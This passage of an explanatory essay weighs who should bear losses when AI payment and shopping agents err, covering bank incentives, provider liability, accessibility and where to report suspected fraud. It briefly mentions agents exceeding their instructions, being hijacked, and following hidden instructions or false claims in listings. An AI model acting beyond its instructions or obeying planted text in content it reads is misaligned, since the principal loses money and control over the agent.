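Suppose a check costs $40,000 per million agent payments and prevents $100,000 of losses. It is clearly worth having. A bank that bears every loss will buy it, but a bank that bears only 30% saves $30,000 and loses money on the check. It needs to bear more than 40% before the check pays for itself. (These figures are invented, and a bank may also care about its reputation.)

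Making Ruth bear the loss gives her good reason to choose her agent carefully, set low limits and read her statements. But she can't see how the agent behaves with other customers, and she may not notice a mistake until the money has gone. Kacy Kim, a marketing professor quoted by Colliander, observes that consumers approve goals, not every click. The bank sees payments from many customers, so it is better placed to spot a pattern, but it has less reason to look when Ruth bears the loss. In its terms, as quoted by Faisal, Wells Fargo says it does "not monitor, screen, or review AI Agent activities".

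If shops bear the loss through disputed card payments, they have good reason to ask for credentials and check strange delivery addresses, but also to block agents altogether, since one $218 fraud can wipe out the profit on several legitimate orders. Shops can do little about a scam that never involves them, such as the one in case four.

Making banks refund scam victims encourages them to detect scams. The British scheme makes the receiving bank pay half the refund, which gives it a reason to close money mule accounts. But banks may also delay more legitimate payments, and some customers may falsely blame their agents to get refunds.

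Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out, because agents could move customers' idle cash to accounts that pay more. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and that paying 3% to keep this money would cost them $47 billion a year, nearly half their combined earnings. The security concerns may still be genuine, but a regulator should ask for evidence of them before accepting a complete ban.

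The banks' public warnings deserve similar care. In September, a group of global banks published principles for AI shopping (PYMNTS, *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side*, 2026). They also warned that agents could expose card details and weaken payment security, and that the technology might outpace consumer protections (Revell, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*, 2026). These risks are real, but two months later some large US banks responded to similar risks by placing more of the losses on customers.

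At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should instead bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS). This is one official's opinion, not a rule, but there is a good argument for it. The provider has the instructions and the logs, and can change the software for every customer at once. Louck and colleagues found that some models nearly always believed a false product claim while others almost never did, so a provider that paid for such mistakes would have a strong reason to choose a resistant model.

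The attorney's proposal would cover case two but not necessarily case three, where the agent stays within its instructions. It wouldn't help with the stranger in case one or the caller in case four. A hobbyist who publishes a free agent couldn't pay many claims. Providers might protect themselves by asking users to approve every step, which would move the work back to Ruth and encourage her to approve steps without reading them.

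It might be sensible for the loss to fall on whoever could have prevented it. The provider would pay if its agent ignored a clear limit, and the bank or wallet would pay if it had the limit and failed to check it. Ruth would pay if she set the limit too high. Case three is difficult because the dishonest seller should pay but may have disappeared. The marketplace is the next best candidate, since it can check the seller's claim and hold back the seller's money.

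### When refusing agents shuts people out

Few people depend on an AI agent today. Colliander reports that Sucharita Kodali, an analyst at Forrester, told *Wired* that most people don't even know what agents are. But a person who can't see a bank's website, or can't hold a mouse steadily, may find an agent far more useful than Ruth does. If the bank blocks the agent, that person might have to share a password with a neighbour or wait for a relative to visit.

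Bank of America's preference for human approval would work for many of these customers, if they can use the approval screen. Someone who relies on an agent because she finds screens confusing may not be able to. US disability law requires businesses that serve the public to make reasonable changes for disabled customers. It is unclear whether letting an AI agent into an account counts as a reasonable change, and a bank could argue that it creates too great a risk.

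A bank can often reduce the risk without banning agents. It could let a registered agent pay Ruth's rent and electricity bill up to a fixed amount, but require her approval by phone for a transfer to anyone new. Wells Fargo's terms reportedly allow it to require customers to register their agents, which could be a step towards this. The bank would then know which agent it was dealing with and could cancel the agent's access directly, so Ruth wouldn't have to prove that she had revoked it.

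A third party can also refuse a single transaction and keep serving the agent. If a shop doubts the $240 order, it can decline that order, tell Ruth why through another channel, and let the agent keep buying washing powder. It should also offer her another way to place the order. Banning the agent permanently after one false alarm harms her much more than delaying the vacuum cleaner.

### Where to report a suspicion

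The best place to report a problem depends on what the third party has seen and whether the money can still be stopped.

| Suspicion | Whom to contact |
|---|---|
| A fraudulent payment is in progress | The principal's bank, using a number from its website or card. In the UK, dialling 159 reaches most large banks |
| An agent is exceeding its instructions or seems hijacked | The company that provides the agent, and the principal through another channel |
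| A listing contains a false claim or hidden instructions | The marketplace or website that hosts it |
| Somebody is committing fraud online | In the US, the Federal Trade Commission and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In England and Wales, Report Fraud |
| Somebody is exploiting an older or disabled adult | In the US, the state's adult protective services. In the UK, the local council's adult safeguarding team. Anywhere, the police if there is immediate danger |
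| A bank refuses a refund that the customer thinks she is owed | In the US, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In the UK, the Financial Ombudsman Service |

A shop assistant doesn't need proof to make a report. She should describe what happened without guessing at motives, because an AI agent's odd behaviour might come from a software fault. The most useful details are the time, the payee, the delivery address, any credential the agent presented, and a copy of the listing it read. The seller can edit a false listing within minutes, so it helps to save the copy before contacting anyone.

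The Senior Safe Act of 2018 protects a US bank and its trained staff from being sued for reporting suspected exploitation of a customer aged 65 or over to the authorities, provided they act in good faith and with reasonable care. If the bank also files a suspicious activity report with the Treasury, it must keep that report secret, so it may be unable to tell Ruth's daughter what it has done.

Unlike these public bodies, the provider of a misbehaving agent can usually switch it off. The provider can also check whether the same listing or instruction has affected other customers. A shop that sees several agents from one company make the same strange purchase should therefore tell that company immediately, even if it has already cancelled the orders.
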